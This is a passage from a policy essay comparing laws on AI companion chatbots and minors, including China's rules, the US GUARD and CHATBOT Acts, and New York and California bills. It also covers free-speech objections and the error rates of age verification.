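China's rules on human-like interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, combine guardians' consent and a special mode for minors with values that the state requires. Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, a company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters, limit time and prevent payments. Companies would have to move users they suspected of being minors into the minors' mode and let them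 appeal.

That draft gave parents less information than the CHATBOT Act would, because it offered them a summary rather than a full record of conversations. It also told companies to train their systems on data consistent with core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture, and it prohibited content involving "illegal religious activities". A Christian father in Shanghai could block a character he disliked, but he couldn't exempt his family's chatbot from the state's values. Unlike New York's legislators, who restrict how a chatbot may present its opinions to a child, China's regulators prescribe some of the opinions.

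| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who prevails in a disagreement | Does it reach values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | On the Senate calendar | Congress, over parents, minors and companies | Indirectly, by removing companions |
| CHATBOT Act | Approved in committee | Parents, on access, time, memory and privacy | Not the chatbot's answers |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed | Parents, on a child's settings; the state, on companies' safety duties | Mainly through memory |
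| New York's S9051B | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The state, apparently even over willing parents | Yes, through opinions and authority |
| China's rules | In force | The state on content; guardians over children on consent | Yes, directly |
| EU data and AI rules | In force | Parents on a young child's data; the state on harmful manipulation | Hardly |
| Australia's codes | In force | The regulator and the industry codes, on harmful material | No |
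| Brazil's Law 15.211 | In force | Parents on many settings; the state on companies' duties | Only through its general principles |

A child can decide for herself in very few of these cases. She can usually refuse to use a chatbot, and in Belgium she can consent to data processing at 13, but the American measures give her no way to overrule a parent who monitors or restricts her chatbot use too much.

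### The free-speech objection

American critics argue that several of these measures violate the First Amendment. Their strongest precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that laws requiring a parent's prior consent to speech "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto".

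His remark fits the CHATBOT Act's rule for teenagers fairly well. A 16-year-old who wanted to ask a chatbot about atheism would need a parent's permission to open an account, even if his parents had never objected to the subject. The GUARD Act wouldn't give his parents even a veto, and they might also challenge it under the Supreme Court's parental-rights cases.

Supporters of the CHATBOT Act can answer that it regulates accounts and data, and that federal law has long required parental consent before websites collect personal information from children under 13. That comparison is fair for a ten-year-old but much weaker for a 17-year-old. Cruz defended a separate bill on pornography by citing the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding age checks in Texas. But minors have no constitutional right to see pornography, while most of what they ask chatbots about is lawful for them to read.

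Courts may also decide that a chatbot's output isn't speech. In 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the federal judge declined to hold that it was. Even if higher courts ruled that it isn't speech, a teenager could still claim a right to look for information.

New York's rule on opinions looks especially open to challenge because it depends on what the chatbot says. Its defenders could compare it to a rule against false labelling, since a chatbot that claims to have missed a child is misleading her. This comparison works well for claims of affection, but less well when a pupil asks which side of a historical argument is more convincing and the chatbot has to avoid calling its answer an opinion.

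Vague wording adds to the problem, because companies may remove lawful material to be safe. The Indian Express article *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. A tutor that tells a struggling boy his essay is excellent may be flattering him, but a developer who removed all praise would make a worse tutor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

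### Proving a user's age

A law that treats minors differently gives companies a reason to find out who is a minor. EFF (2026) told senators in August that adults would have to prove they weren't teenagers. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that adults would lose the ability to speak anonymously. Someone asking about leaving a religion or a violent husband might reasonably be unwilling to upload a passport first.

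The GUARD Act would accept government identification, age information from a bank, phone or app store, or another commercially reasonable method of verifying age. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed and couldn't sell or share it. Those limits address part of the privacy objection, though they can't prevent every leak. EFF also complains that the bill offers no appeal to people whose age a system gets wrong.

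Even a fairly accurate age check would make many mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and the check is right 95% of the time for both minors and adults. It would miss 5,000 minors and classify 45,000 adults as minors, so about a third of the people it shut out would be adults. Most of these adults could probably fix the mistake by showing identification, which is what EFF wants to avoid.

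The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, expressly doesn't require age verification. It applies when a company knows a user's age or should have known it from the circumstances. EFF expects companies to check ages anyway to protect themselves from liability. The Congressional Research Service made a similar prediction about two broader online safety bills that also don't require checks, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

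The CHATBOT Act would also raise the question of whether the adult who consents is really the teenager's parent, which is harder to verify than age. The act wouldn't require government identification to prove the relationship. That protects privacy, but it may let a 15-year-old get consent from an older cousin instead.

California lets companies avoid checking ages if they give everyone the protections meant for children. An adult would then face the two-hour daily limit until the company actually knew she was an adult, so many adults would probably choose to prove their age.

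Ambrose suggests that Congress require phones and computers to offer a "child flag", a setting that a parent could switch on once to tell apps that the user is underage. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and chatbots wouldn't need to collect children's identification. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and a teenager using an old phone without the flag would look like an adult.
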